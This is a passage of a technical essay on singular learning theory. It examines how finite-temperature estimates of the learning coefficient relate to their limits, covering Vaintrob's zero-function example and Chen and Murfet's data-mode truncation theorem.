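The thermal coefficient has the same correction, with log t in place of log(1/ε). Both corrections are negative when the multiplicity m exceeds 1. Prediction loss has a similar correction. For models that can represent the true distribution, Kurumadani gives the Bayesian learner's expected loss above the best achievable as λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n), or λ − (m − 1)/log n in units of 1/n.

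With m = 2 and t = 8,690, the correction is about 0.1, which is negligible next to a coefficient of 1,000. But the correction grows with m, and m can grow with the size of the model. If the loss is a sum over 1,000 pairs of parameters, each with its own crossing on its own unit square, then λ = 500 and m = 1,001. At t = 8,690 each pair contributes 0.409, so the thermal coefficient is 409, which is 18% below its limit of 500. The percentage is the same for any number of pairs.

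The correction formula is also accurate only when log(1/ε) is much larger than m − 1. The product of the squares of ten parameters, each between 0 and 1, has λ = 1/2 and m = 10. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives −0.15, which is impossible because the volume shrinks as ε does. The exact effective coefficient is 0.059, about an eighth of λ. Subtracting the logarithmic term is therefore not a safe way to correct an estimate when the model's multiplicity is unknown.

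### Many directions with different curvatures

In a purely quadratic loss, the curvatures affect only the constant in front of ε^(d/2). *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives this constant as |det H|^(−1/2), up to a numerical factor, where H is the Hessian.

The exponent changes with scale only if something other than the quadratic loss limits the flat directions. A quartic term can do this, as in c²w² + w⁴, and so can the pull γ that keeps samples near w*. With the pull, the thermal coefficient is the earlier sum over the curvatures h_i:

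λ(t) = ½ Σ t h_i / (t h_i + γ)

Suppose the curvatures follow a power law, h_i = i^(−a) with a > 1. Direction i is above the threshold γ/t when i is less than (t/γ)^(1/a), so the number of directions that count grows as t^(1/a). Replacing the sum by an integral gives the constant:

λ(t) ≈ [π / (2a sin(π/a))] (t/γ)^(1/a)

The growth continues until there are no more directions to add, at around t = γd^a. The table shows the exact sum for 10,000 directions with a = 2 and γ = 1. Its limit is 5,000.

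| t | λ(t) | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| 10⁴ | 78 | 39 |
| 10⁶ | 735 | 392 |
| 10⁸ | 3,927 | 3,213 |
| 10¹⁰ | 4,983 | 4,967 |

At t = 10,000, which corresponds to about 117,000 examples at β = 1/log n, the estimate is under 2% of the limit. The low value comes entirely from the spread of curvatures and the choice of γ, since this loss has no singularity and no change from quadratic to quartic. Raising γ from 1 to 100 at this t would cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

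While λ(t) grows as t^(1/a), the learning capacity is (1 − 1/a)λ(t), or about half of λ(t) when a = 2. The ratio of learning capacity to λ(t) therefore gives the local power of the spectrum from a single well-sampled run. It doesn't show how many directions remain below the threshold, and that number determines the limit.

### Earlier dimensions that depend on sample size

Statisticians used sums of this kind long before anyone estimated learning coefficients. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define the effective dimensionality of a Hessian with eigenvalues h_i as Σ h_i/(h_i + z), where z is a positive constant. For a quadratic loss, this equals 2λ(t) when z = γ/t. They trace the idea to 1979 work on splines and to David MacKay, who used it in 1992 to count how many directions in a Bayesian neural network the data had determined. In their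 experiments on an image classifier, once the training loss was low, effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as the network got wider.

For large networks, Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero and contribute little. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the spectrum. In the example with h_i = i^(−2) and t = 10,000, the 9,900 directions below the threshold each contribute little, but together they supply half of λ(t).

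Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, study the same growth by varying the number of training examples N. They relate the learning capacity to the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that falls roughly as 1/N. Their closed formula for a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior is d/2 minus a term proportional to the average of 1/h_i. This first-order expansion holds only when every curvature h_i is well above the threshold, so it doesn't describe the growth phase.

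Chen and colleagues retrained actual networks on samples of different sizes and fitted the learning capacity with an S-shaped curve in log N. One image classifier with 298,542 weights had a learning capacity of about 5,800. An S-shaped curve has a flat top whatever the spectrum, so the flat top of the fit doesn't show that the directions run out. Their polynomial fits gave similar estimates, which supports the values at the sample sizes they tested but not an extrapolation beyond them.

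A different line of work starts from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's predicted distribution changes as the parameters move. When the model represents the true distribution exactly, this matrix equals the Hessian of the excess loss at the true parameters. In *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020), Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues count the cells of width about 1/√n needed to cover the parameter space, with distance measured by the Fisher matrix. They rescale the matrix so that its average eigenvalue is 1. If it is the same everywhere and has eigenvalues f_i, their dimension is

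Σ log(1 + κf_i) / log κ, with κ = n/2π

Differentiating half the numerator with respect to log κ gives ½ Σ κf_i/(κf_i + 1), which is the formula for λ(t) with κ in place of t/γ. So 2λ(t) is the slope of the log count, whereas Berezniuk and colleagues divide the log count itself by log κ. Apart from a remainder that fades as κ grows, their ratio is the average of the slope over all coarser scales, so it lags behind changes in the slope.

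The slope and the ratio can differ greatly. For the 10,000 directions with curvatures i^(−2), rescaled in this way, the slope gives 7,806 and the ratio gives 2,312 at n = 100,000. Both are far above the unrescaled value of 2λ(t) at t = 10,000, which is 156, because the rescaling multiplies every curvature by about 6,000. Berezniuk and colleagues note that their dimension converges slowly when the eigenvalues are widely spread, and that it need not increase with n. In their simulations, the dimension of a network with 55 parameters came close to 55 only when n was very large.

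The Fisher-based dimension also has a different limit from 2λ in singular models. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effective dimension of machine learning models* that it converges to the maximum rank of the Fisher matrix over the parameter space. The learning coefficient is instead a minimum over the points that fit best, so singular points can determine λ but have no effect on the maximum rank. For example, the model with mean w³ and a true mean of zero has Fisher information 9w⁴. This is positive everywhere except at w = 0, so the dimension tends to 1, whereas 2λ is 1/3.

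Abbas and colleagues introduce a local version that averages over a ball around the trained parameters and replaces n by a multiple of n/log n. In their experiments, it correlated with generalisation error and rose when they trained on randomised labels. It still doesn't recover λ at a singularity. In the w³ model it tends to 1 even for a ball centred on w = 0, and the radius makes no difference because the rescaling cancels it.

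Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, object that the generalisation bounds for these dimensions require the logarithm of the Fisher matrix to vary smoothly. Models with more parameters than they need violate this condition because some eigenvalues of their Fisher matrix are zero or nearly zero. They remove the condition by covering the parameter space in two stages, first dividing it into patches and then covering each patch with much smaller cells. But their measure is ζd plus (1 − ζ) times a term similar to the 2020 dimension, where d is the number of parameters, and their bound requires ζ to be at least 2/3. For a network with a million weights, the measure in the bound therefore can't be below about 667,000, however flat the loss is.

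## How far from the limit can a measured value be in a neural network?

In the LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob gives two reasons to distrust the limit for neural networks. First, the limit can depend on features of the loss that are too small to matter. Second, even a meaningful limit may appear only at scales that no experiment reaches. His main example of the second problem contained an error, which affects how well it supports his point.

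### Small changes to the loss

Vaintrob calls exact degeneracy unstable and compares it to the degree of a polynomial. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval arbitrarily closely, but a typical continuous function isn't a polynomial, so it has no degree. Similarly, adding almost any small smooth function to a loss with flat or quartic directions makes the loss curve upward in every direction at its new minimum, so λ = d/2. In the model with mean w³, moving the true parameter away from zero had this effect.

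If real losses are like this, the limit is half the parameter count for every network of a given size, so it can't be used to tell a simple solution from a complicated one. An earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the theory's guarantees require the singularity to be exact at infinite data, and that the errors at finite data could be very large in high-dimensional models.

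Measurements at a finite scale are stable under small perturbations of the loss. If a perturbation changes the excess loss by at most δ at every parameter, the integral Z(t) changes by a factor of at most e^(tδ). Since λ(t) is the slope of −log Z against log t, its average between t/e and t changes by at most about 1.4tδ. For λ(t) = 1,000, t = 8,690 and δ = 0.001, the change is at most 12, or about 1%. The same perturbation could move the limit from 1,000 to half the parameter count.

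The instability argument is weak at the word "arbitrary". The loss depends on the weights only through the network's output, so changing the data can't remove a degeneracy that leaves the output unchanged on every input. ReLU networks have one such degeneracy for each hidden unit. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output on any input. *neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introductory post, mentions this rescaling symmetry.

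The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units changes λ very little. A network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs, trained with squared error, has 814,090 parameters, so a minimum with no degeneracy would have λ = 407,045. The symmetry adds 1,024 flat directions, which lowers λ by 512, or 0.13%. Attention heads have a larger symmetry because their output depends on products of weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, this symmetry gives about 1.2 million flat directions, or 1% of the number of parameters. Both symmetries are the same for almost all weights in a given architecture, so they don't help to compare two trained networks that share one.

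Some robust degeneracies do differ between networks. If a ReLU unit is off by a clear margin on every possible input, small changes to any of its weights have no effect. In the network above, each such unit makes 795 parameters exactly flat, and they stay flat if the targets change slightly. The limit can therefore carry some information about a trained ReLU network.

A smooth activation such as tanh has no exact off state, so in theorems about singular tanh networks the degeneracy usually comes from redundant hidden units. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) assumes that a network with fewer hidden units can represent the true distribution exactly. Real data are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, so the instability argument is strongest here.

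### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob's second argument grants that the singularity is exact. In his example, a network with one input x and 128 hidden tanh units has to learn the function that is zero everywhere:

f(x) = Σ a_i tanh(b_i x)

The network has no biases, so its parameters are 128 input weights b_i and 128 output weights a_i. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian, and a penalty keeps the output weights from growing without bound. The lowest possible loss is zero, so the excess loss K is the average of f(x)², up to a constant factor.

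Hermite polynomials turn this average into a sum. There is one of each degree k, scaled so that its square averages 1 over the Gaussian, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. If f has coefficient c_k on the polynomial of degree k, then

K = Σ c_k²

Only odd degrees appear because tanh is an odd function. Vaintrob calls the terms modes.

The coefficients shrink quickly as the degree k rises, at a rate that depends on how far the function can extend into the complex plane before it becomes infinite. tanh(x) becomes infinite at distance π/2 from the real line, so c_k² shrinks roughly as e^(−π√k). When Vaintrob tested random networks of this kind with input weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, their average squared coefficients followed this prediction.

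A mode can affect the tempered posterior only if its contribution to the loss is at least about 1/t. Mode k therefore stays invisible until t reaches roughly e^(π√k). (Vaintrob works with the exact population loss, so his sample size plays the role of t.) The output is linear in the output weights, and if the prior favours small output weights, each visible mode can add at most 1/2 to λ(t). The invisible modes together add almost nothing. About (log t)²/(2π²) odd modes are visible at a given t, so

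λ(t) ≤ (log t)²/(4π²), approximately.

The constants here and below are a reconstruction from the decay rate, and they ignore constant factors in the mode sizes. The thresholds are therefore orders of magnitude:

| Highest visible mode | t needed | Visible odd modes | Ceiling on λ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 12,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 7 million | 13 | 6.5 |
| 99 | 4 × 10¹³ | 50 | 25 |
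| 255 | 6 × 10²¹ | 128 | 64 |

The post took the limit to be 64. If all the output weights are zero, the output is zero whatever the input weights are. This leaves 128 directions in which the loss rises quadratically, so λ is at most 128/2 = 64. Vaintrob believed that the network's other minima didn't lower this value. On that basis, the measured value wouldn't reach the limit until t was around 10²².

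Integrating the ceiling over log t gives an upper bound of (log t)³/(12π²) on the free energy. This bound is cubic in log t, whereas the limiting law is linear. At t = 1,000,000 the bound is about 22, while 64 log t is about 884. In this example the network learns the zero function with far less data than one would predict from a coefficient of 64.

The upper bound shows only that λ(t) grows no faster than (log t)². Vaintrob also conjectured that λ(t) grows at that rate, which would follow if the visible modes varied independently. He could not prove this, so he sampled the network at a range of temperatures. The estimates were consistent with quadratic growth in log t.

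He called low-temperature sampling "notoriously finicky" and said that the measurement might be flawed. There is also reason to expect slower growth than the conjecture predicts, because the modes are not independent. Hidden units with similar input weights compute similar functions, and a combination of units whose low modes cancel has smaller high modes than a single unit of the same size. The high modes therefore become visible later than the table suggests. An experiment in the range where λ(t) is still rising also doesn't test where it will level off.

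### The correct limit

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, commented under the post that the limit is much smaller than 64. Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. Vaintrob agreed and said he had misremembered the coefficient as half the width.

The exact value follows from a theorem of Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*. For one input, one output and h hidden tanh units learning the zero function, the coefficient at the point where all weights are zero is

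λ = (i² + i + h)/(4i + 2), where i is √h rounded down.

For h = 128, i is 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. For large h it is close to √h/2.

The coefficient is so small because the network can make its high modes negligible by shrinking its input weights. The Taylor series of tanh contains odd powers, so the output is a sum of terms x, x³, x⁵ and so on. The coefficient of x^(2j−1) is proportional to

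S_j = Σ a_i b_i^(2j−1)

Suppose all the input weights are smaller than some ρ. This confines the parameters to a fraction of about ρ¹²⁸ of the original volume, but it also makes S_j at most of order ρ^(2j−1). For the loss to be below ε, each S_j has to be below about √ε. If ρ^(2j−1) is already that small, this condition doesn't reduce the volume any further. Otherwise it multiplies the remaining volume by √ε/ρ^(2j−1).

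The largest volume comes from ρ = ε^(1/46). Confining the input weights then contributes 128/46 = 2.78 to the exponent, and the conditions on the first eleven sums contribute 2.87. The twelfth sum is already of order √ε and later ones are smaller, so they contribute nothing. The total is 5.65, which matches the theorem. Aoyagi assumes inputs from a bounded range, but this calculation gives the same exponent for Gaussian inputs.

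Kurumadani compares the same trade-off to shopping on a budget, where the budget is the number of input weights and the prices are the orders of the terms in the activation's Taylor series. For tanh, the orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With 128 input weights, the first eleven terms use 121, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the twelfth, which has order 23. The total is 11.30 terms, and λ is half of that.

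### Which minima the number 64 describes

The figure of 64 is correct for most of the network's minima, taken locally. If the output weights are zero and the input weights are fixed at different nonzero values, the loss is an ordinary quadratic function of the 128 output weights. Aoyagi's theorem gives the local coefficient at each kind of minimum:

| Input weights (output weights all zero) | Local λ |
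|---|---|
| Nonzero, no two with the same absolute value | 64 |
| All equal to the same nonzero value | 8.22 |
| All zero | 5.65 |

The coefficient for the whole model is the smallest of the local coefficients, so it is 5.65. An estimate started from a randomly chosen minimum and held close to it has a limit of 64. At that minimum the Hessian has 128 positive eigenvalues, most of them extremely small, so the estimate rises slowly with t, as it did for the quadratic loss with curvatures i^(−a).

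Vaintrob's argument therefore still holds for the local coefficient at a typical minimum. For the whole model, the mode ceiling reaches 5.65 at t ≈ 3 million, or about 55 million examples at β = 1/log n. That is about 15 orders of magnitude below the threshold for 64, and feasible in a real experiment. At this width, the argument no longer shows that the whole model's limit is out of reach.

Below 3 million, the ceiling keeps the estimate under the limit, but above that it doesn't guarantee that the estimate converges. The calculation with shrinking weights gives a reason to doubt that it does. That calculation describes the asymptotic regime only when the input weights are small enough for the leading Taylor terms to dominate, and their typical size there is ε^(1/46). At ε = 1/3,000,000 this is 0.72, so the weights have hardly shrunk. They reach 0.1 only at ε = 10⁻⁴⁶.

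Wider networks need much larger t even with the corrected coefficient:

| Width | λ for the whole model | Ceiling reaches it at t | Local λ at a typical minimum | Ceiling reaches it at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.65 | 3 × 10⁶ | 64 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 1,024 | 16 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 512 | about 10⁶² |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5,000 | about 10¹⁹³ |

The logarithm of the required t grows as the fourth root of the width for the whole model and as the square root of the width for a typical minimum. In both cases, t grows more slowly than the "roughly exponential in model size" of the original post, but faster than any power of the width.

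Vaintrob replied to Gerraty that the basic problem remains after the correction, because the bound on the free energy still holds until t is very large. He is right about the free energy. At t = 1,000,000 and width 128, the free energy is at most 22, while λ log t is 78 with λ = 5.65. This is consistent with the limiting law, which omits a bounded term that here is negative and cancels most of λ log t. The effect on λ(t) is smaller at this width, since its ceiling at the same t is 4.8, only 15% below the limit.

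### Other activations and more inputs

The post claimed that the conclusion holds for any analytic activation, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Gerraty's counterexample was a linear network, f(x) = x Σ a_i b_i, which has only one mode at any width and whose excess loss is the square of a single sum. Aoyagi's paper shows more generally that a two-layer linear network learning the zero function has λ = MN/2 once the width exceeds M + N, where N and M are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With one input and one output, λ = 1/2 whether the width is 128 or a million, so the amount of data needed to get close to this value does not have to grow exponentially with width.

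Gerraty added that the coefficient stays independent of width when a softmax follows the linear layers, and under some conditions in ReLU networks. He cited *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), which covers deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks. For example, a ReLU network of any width with one input and no biases computes a multiple of ReLU(x) plus a multiple of ReLU(−x), so two numbers determine its output and λ can't exceed 1.

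Vaintrob accepted the linear case, which his post had already listed as an exception, along with shallow quadratic networks and models with around 20 parameters. He added that an activation whose Taylor series has large gaps would also have a low coefficient. Kurumadani's rule gives the size of this effect at width 128 with one input and one output:

| Activation | Orders in the Taylor series | λ for the zero function |
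|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 |
| A series with only square orders | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | at most 3.38 |
| tanh(x) | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5.65 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)) | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | at most 5.89 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 7.75 |

The coefficient therefore grows with width only if the activation is analytic and has infinitely many nonzero Taylor terms. It grows more slowly if the degrees of those terms are far apart.

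The number of inputs matters even more. Vaintrob expects the gap between the limit and measured values to widen in messier settings, including those with higher-dimensional data. But judging by the mode count, more inputs should narrow the gap for a shallow tanh network. With one input there is one mode of each odd degree, so 128 visible modes require degrees up to 255. With five inputs there are 5 modes of degree 1, 35 of degree 3 and 126 of degree 5, or 166 in total. If each hidden unit's input weights have a combined length of about 1, modes of degree 5 start to become visible at around t = e^(π√5), or about 1,100. Constant factors could raise this considerably, but not to the roughly 10²² that the same formula gives for degree 255.

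The limit for the whole model may also be higher with more inputs. Kurumadani's upper bound at width 128 rises from 5.65 with one input to 18 with two and 64 with five, though he shows that the true value can be lower than the bound with two or more inputs. Still, the extreme gap in the zero-function example depends on a hidden layer of 128 units having only one input. The mode argument gives no reason to expect a gap that large in a shallow network with hundreds of inputs.

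Deep networks could also differ because, as Vaintrob suggests, later layers may remove errors made by earlier ones. Weights far from any singularity would then have a loss too close to the minimum to distinguish from it at realistic t. Such weights would add volume at every scale an experiment can reach without affecting the limit. Vaintrob offers no calculation or experiment for this. He also expects singularities to matter at fairly coarse scales, in low-dimensional parts of a larger model such as the few frequencies that a network uses for modular addition.

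## Which patterns in the data does a finite-temperature estimate respond to?

Vaintrob's modes are patterns in a network's output, whereas Chen and Murfet break down the data (text, for a language model) into patterns of different sizes. Their main theorem gives conditions under which removing the smallest patterns from the data hardly changes the estimate. They use it to explain why estimates look reasonable partway through training, when the weights are not at a minimum of the loss.

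### Modes of a next-token table

Suppose a text contains only three contexts, with these probabilities for the next token:

| Context | Share of text | "tea" | "coffee" | "to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup of" | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "mug of" | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "in order" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the modes, multiply each row of probabilities by the square root of the context's share, then take the singular value decomposition. This writes the table as a sum of terms. Each term is a number, the singular value, times a set of weights on the contexts times a set of weights on the next tokens. Chen and Murfet call each term a mode:

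| Singular value | Contexts | Next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | "in order" | "to" |
| 0.50 | "cup of" and "mug of" equally | "tea" and "coffee" equally |
| 0.10 | "cup of" minus "mug of" | "tea" minus "coffee" |

The mode for "in order to" is an absolute bigram, meaning a context and a continuation that occur only with each other. The mode's singular value is the square root of the bigram's probability. The mode with singular value 0.50 captures that both drink contexts precede a drink, and the mode with the smallest singular value captures the slight preference for tea in cups and coffee in mugs.

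Dropping the smallest mode makes tea and coffee equally likely after both contexts. The result is an example of what Chen and Murfet call an effective true distribution. In larger tables, deleting modes can leave negative probabilities, so they define the effective true distribution as the one closest to the true distribution among those built only from the kept modes. Distance here is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution.

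The population loss on text drawn from this distribution is the truncated loss L^(χ), where χ denotes the cutoff. A network that assigns equal probability to tea and coffee after each context minimises the truncated loss, but its full loss is 0.0101 above the minimum.

### Modes in real text

Chen and Murfet computed modes for samples of 15,000 to 25,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They split the text into tokens with Pythia-70M's tokeniser. Pythia-70M is a small open language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They used only its tokeniser, so this part of the paper involves no trained network and no estimate of a learning coefficient.

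The largest mode for single-token contexts pairs words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma. For two-token contexts, one large mode pairs "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with "to", and another pairs an opening bracket and a Roman numeral with a closing bracket. These are recognisable patterns of English. Most resemble the drinks mode more than an absolute bigram, because many contexts share one continuation.

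However, Chen and Murfet left out the square-root weighting when they processed real text. Without it, a mode's singular value depends on how many different contexts the mode covers, however rare they are. The "to" mode has a singular value of 46.18, whereas no singular value can exceed 1 with the weighting. The square of 46.18 is 2,133, and the mode's main contexts each have a weight of 0.0216, as they would if the mode covered about 2,140 contexts equally. They present the results only as an indication of the kinds of patterns to expect, and we can't tell from the published values which modes a given temperature would reveal.

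(The paper's formula for many contexts that share one continuation y also contains a slip. With the weighting, the singular value is √q(y), where q(y) is the probability of y, without the printed factor for the number of contexts.)

### The insensitivity theorem

The theorem compares two SGLD runs that start from the same weights and use the same random noise. One run trains on batches of real text, and the other on batches from the effective true distribution. Let λ̂ and λ̂^(χ) be the two estimates. The hypotheses concern a region of weights that contains both runs:

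- The gradients of the full and truncated population losses differ by less than A.
- The two losses themselves differ by less than B.
- The gradient of the batch loss changes by at most M per unit of distance in weight space, and the loss by at most Q.
- tM is smaller than γ and larger than γ minus 2 divided by the step size.
- The dataset and the batches are large enough for their losses and gradients to be close to the population values.

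For a constant step size, the theorem then gives, with high probability and up to small error terms,

|λ̂ − λ̂^(χ)| < tQA / (γ/t − M) + 2tB

The proof tracks the distance between the two runs. At each step the mismatch in gradients pushes them apart and the pull towards w* brings them back together, so their separation stays below A/(γ/t − M). Multiplying by Q bounds the difference in loss that this separation causes, and multiplying by t converts it to a difference in the estimate. The term 2tB covers the change of loss function, once for the sampled weights and once for w*. (The paper's intermediate theorem on the separation prints γ/n where its proof gives γ/(nβ), which matters when working out the role of β.)

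Chen and Murfet prove that the bound follows from the hypotheses. They motivate the hypotheses about A and B but don't prove them, and they don't give a value of A or B for a trained network. For A, they argue that a network with limited capacity has little gradient towards patterns it can't store. They also cite work suggesting that networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones.

The argument for B assumes that every dropped mode is an absolute bigram. With 65,000 possible tokens and an entropy of one bit per token, such modes contribute little to next-token loss once contexts are longer than 33 tokens. But with these figures, all possible absolute bigrams together account for at most about two millionths of the text. The argument therefore doesn't cover the shared-continuation patterns that dominate the modes of real text.

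The condition tM < γ is also restrictive. Chen and Murfet check it against their settings for Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in the same family, which are t = 10, γ = 300 and runs of 100 steps. With these settings, the condition becomes M < 30. They found no measurements of the largest Hessian eigenvalue for large transformers, but cite a value of 150 for an image classifier with 270,000 parameters. Halving t and doubling γ would raise the limit on M to 120. For Q they suggest 10, based on gradient norms from the training of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. If M were 20, the bound would be 10A + 20B.

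M is at least as large as the largest curvature h, so the condition implies th < γ in every direction. Each quadratic direction then contributes less than half of its limiting value, by the earlier formula for localised estimates. If th is much smaller than γ, the contribution is about th/(2γ), which is proportional to the curvature. So where the theorem applies, the pull dominates the estimate and makes it closer to a sum of curvatures than to a count of directions.

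For a perfect sampler, a similar conclusion holds without this condition. If the two losses differ by at most B everywhere, the excess losses above w* differ by at most 2B. The estimate's average between t/e and t then changes by at most about 2.7tB, by the earlier argument about small perturbations. This bound requires neither A nor M, so the insensitivity is more general than the theorem. The insensitivity still requires B to be small compared with 1/t, or at least with λ̂/t.

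### Temperature as a resolution control

Lowering the temperature means raising β, which raises t at fixed n. When t doubles, B has to halve to keep 2tB constant, so fewer small modes can be dropped. The first term of the bound grows even faster, at least as t². Chen and Murfet conclude that as β increases, the estimate includes the complexity of learning rarer bigrams. They noted in 2025 that researchers had hardly studied the effect of β in transformers beyond choosing a workable setting.

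A rough calculation shows which bigrams matter. Suppose a bigram makes up a fraction q of the text, and a network that hasn't learned it guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Its average loss is then higher by q log 50,000, or 10.8q. The bigram starts to affect the tempered posterior when t × 10.8q is around 1:

| t | Rarest visible bigram | Its singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 108 | 0.096 |
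| 1,000 | 1 in 10,800 | 0.0096 |
| 8,690 | 1 in 94,000 | 0.0033 |

The settings used for Pythia-6.9B would therefore reveal only very common bigrams individually. They are also coarse in another sense, because at t = 10 an estimate of 5 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 higher than the trained network's.

Rare patterns can matter together even when each one's effect is too small to detect. If missing one bigram raises the loss by 0.1/t, missing ten thousand such bigrams raises it by 1,000/t. A cutoff therefore has to make the total effect of the dropped modes small, and language has a long tail of rare patterns. Singular values also rank the modes only approximately, because they measure squared errors in probability, while the loss depends on log probabilities.

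*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes a similar difficulty with singular values that follow a power law. In its example, the product of two trainable matrices has to match a fixed target matrix. The singular values of real weight matrices fall roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The post reports that setting the small ones to zero and applying the limiting law to the result gives the wrong free energy, even to first order. It omits the derivation, but a power law clearly has no natural cutoff. With α = 0.4, the hundredth and hundred-and-first singular values differ by 0.4%, so no temperature makes the estimate respond to one and not the other. The smallest 900 of 1,000 singular values make up nearly half of the sum of squares.

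These are singular values of weights, and the modes of text could be distributed differently. Chen and Murfet's theorem also doesn't require a gap, but without one, a cutoff that satisfies the theorem may have to keep almost the whole distribution.

The spacing of the modes should be visible in how the estimate changes with t. The LessWrong post *memorization generalization in practice* proposes measuring the estimate over a range of temperatures to find the circuits, or parts of an algorithm, that a network has learned. It predicts a mostly flat curve for simple algorithms, with transitions where new circuits appear. Closely spaced modes would produce a gradual rise.

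### Estimates away from a minimum

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, which learned bigrams first, then longer common phrases, and later a circuit that copies earlier patterns. The theory requires a local minimum, and an intermediate checkpoint is unlikely to be at one, but the estimates were stable when γ was large enough. Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the estimator reflects some other loss, for which the checkpoint is a critical point.

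Chen and Murfet propose the truncated loss L^(χ) as a candidate. If a network has learned the large modes but not yet the small ones, its weights may be near a minimum of L^(χ), and by the theorem the estimate for L would then be close to the estimate for L^(χ). They say this does not completely resolve the puzzle.

The drinks example can test the idea. Suppose a network has learned everything except the smallest mode, and one parameter w controls that mode. The log-odds of tea over coffee are w³ after "cup of" and −w³ after "mug of". At w = 0 the network gives even odds, which minimises the truncated loss. The full loss has its minimum at w = 0.74, but its gradient at w = 0 is zero. With a uniform prior, no pull and a perfect sampler, the estimates with w* = 0 are:

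| t | Full loss | Truncated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 100 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | −100 | 0.17 |

So the explanation works here at low t. The estimate for the full loss is sensible even though it is taken at a point that doesn't minimise that loss, and it is close to the estimate for the truncated loss. The explanation fails around t = 100, where t times the remaining excess loss of 0.0101 reaches 1. At higher t, the samples settle near the better solution and the estimate becomes negative.

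The same limit applies in general. Suppose w* minimises the truncated loss, but the region also contains weights whose full loss is lower than at w* by D. The truncated loss is no lower at those weights than at w*, so the gap between the two losses changes by at least D. B is therefore at least D/2, and the theorem's bound is at least tD. For D = 0.1, the bound is at least 1 at t = 10 and at least 869 at t = 8,690. For a checkpoint early in training, whose loss still has far to fall, the theorem is useful only if t is small or the region excludes the better weights.

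A strong pull towards w* does keep the samples away from points of lower loss, and this can stabilise the estimate even if the truncated loss plays no part. In a quadratic region where γ is much larger than th, a gradient of norm g at w* lowers the estimate by about t²g²/γ, which is only 0.33 for g = 1, t = 10 and γ = 300. Stable estimates under strong localisation therefore don't favour Chen and Murfet's explanation over this simpler one. Weakening the pull at fixed t would be more informative, because if the unlearned modes produce almost no gradient, the samples should still drift only slowly towards lower loss.

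It is also unclear whether a typical checkpoint minimises any truncated loss. A network that has half-learned several modes fits neither the distribution that includes them nor the one that omits them. We can always construct some loss with its minimum at w* by using the network's own predictions as the targets. The truncated loss is therefore informative only if it predicts which modes the network has learned.

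The estimate can also be useful when the weights are not at a minimum of the loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that its formula resembles expected sharpness, the average rise in loss when the weights are randomly perturbed. Expected sharpness makes sense at any point, but away from a minimum it needs its own justification as a measure of complexity. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) claims only that there is reason to trust how estimates made during training rank attention heads, with no guarantee that the values are accurate.

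### Does this answer Vaintrob?

A commenter under Vaintrob's post on the zero function suggested that Chen and Murfet had studied exactly the phenomenon he described. The comparison has good grounds, since both accounts divide a problem into modes, and in both a mode affects the estimate only when t is large enough.

Vaintrob replied that he liked the paper but that it did not address his point. He thought it cut off part of the training signal but still treated the estimate as pure geometry of the loss landscape. *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues that the finite thickness of low-loss regions, in a huge number of directions, can outweigh the singularity at any realistic amount of data. Replacing one loss with another does not solve that problem.

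His example supports the reply. The target there is zero everywhere, so the data contain no small modes to remove. The Hermite modes belong to the network's output, and the loss penalises all of them whatever the cutoff. The estimate still changes with t over a very wide range. Chen and Murfet's truncated loss likewise penalises a network for producing a dropped pattern, because truncation changes only the target and the loss still covers the whole output.

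The theorem also compares two estimates at the same t, but doesn't relate either one to its limit. In the drinks example both estimates are 0.24 at t = 1, while their limits are 1/6 for the truncated loss and 1/2 for the full loss. Agreement between the estimates therefore doesn't show that they measure the singularity of the truncated loss.

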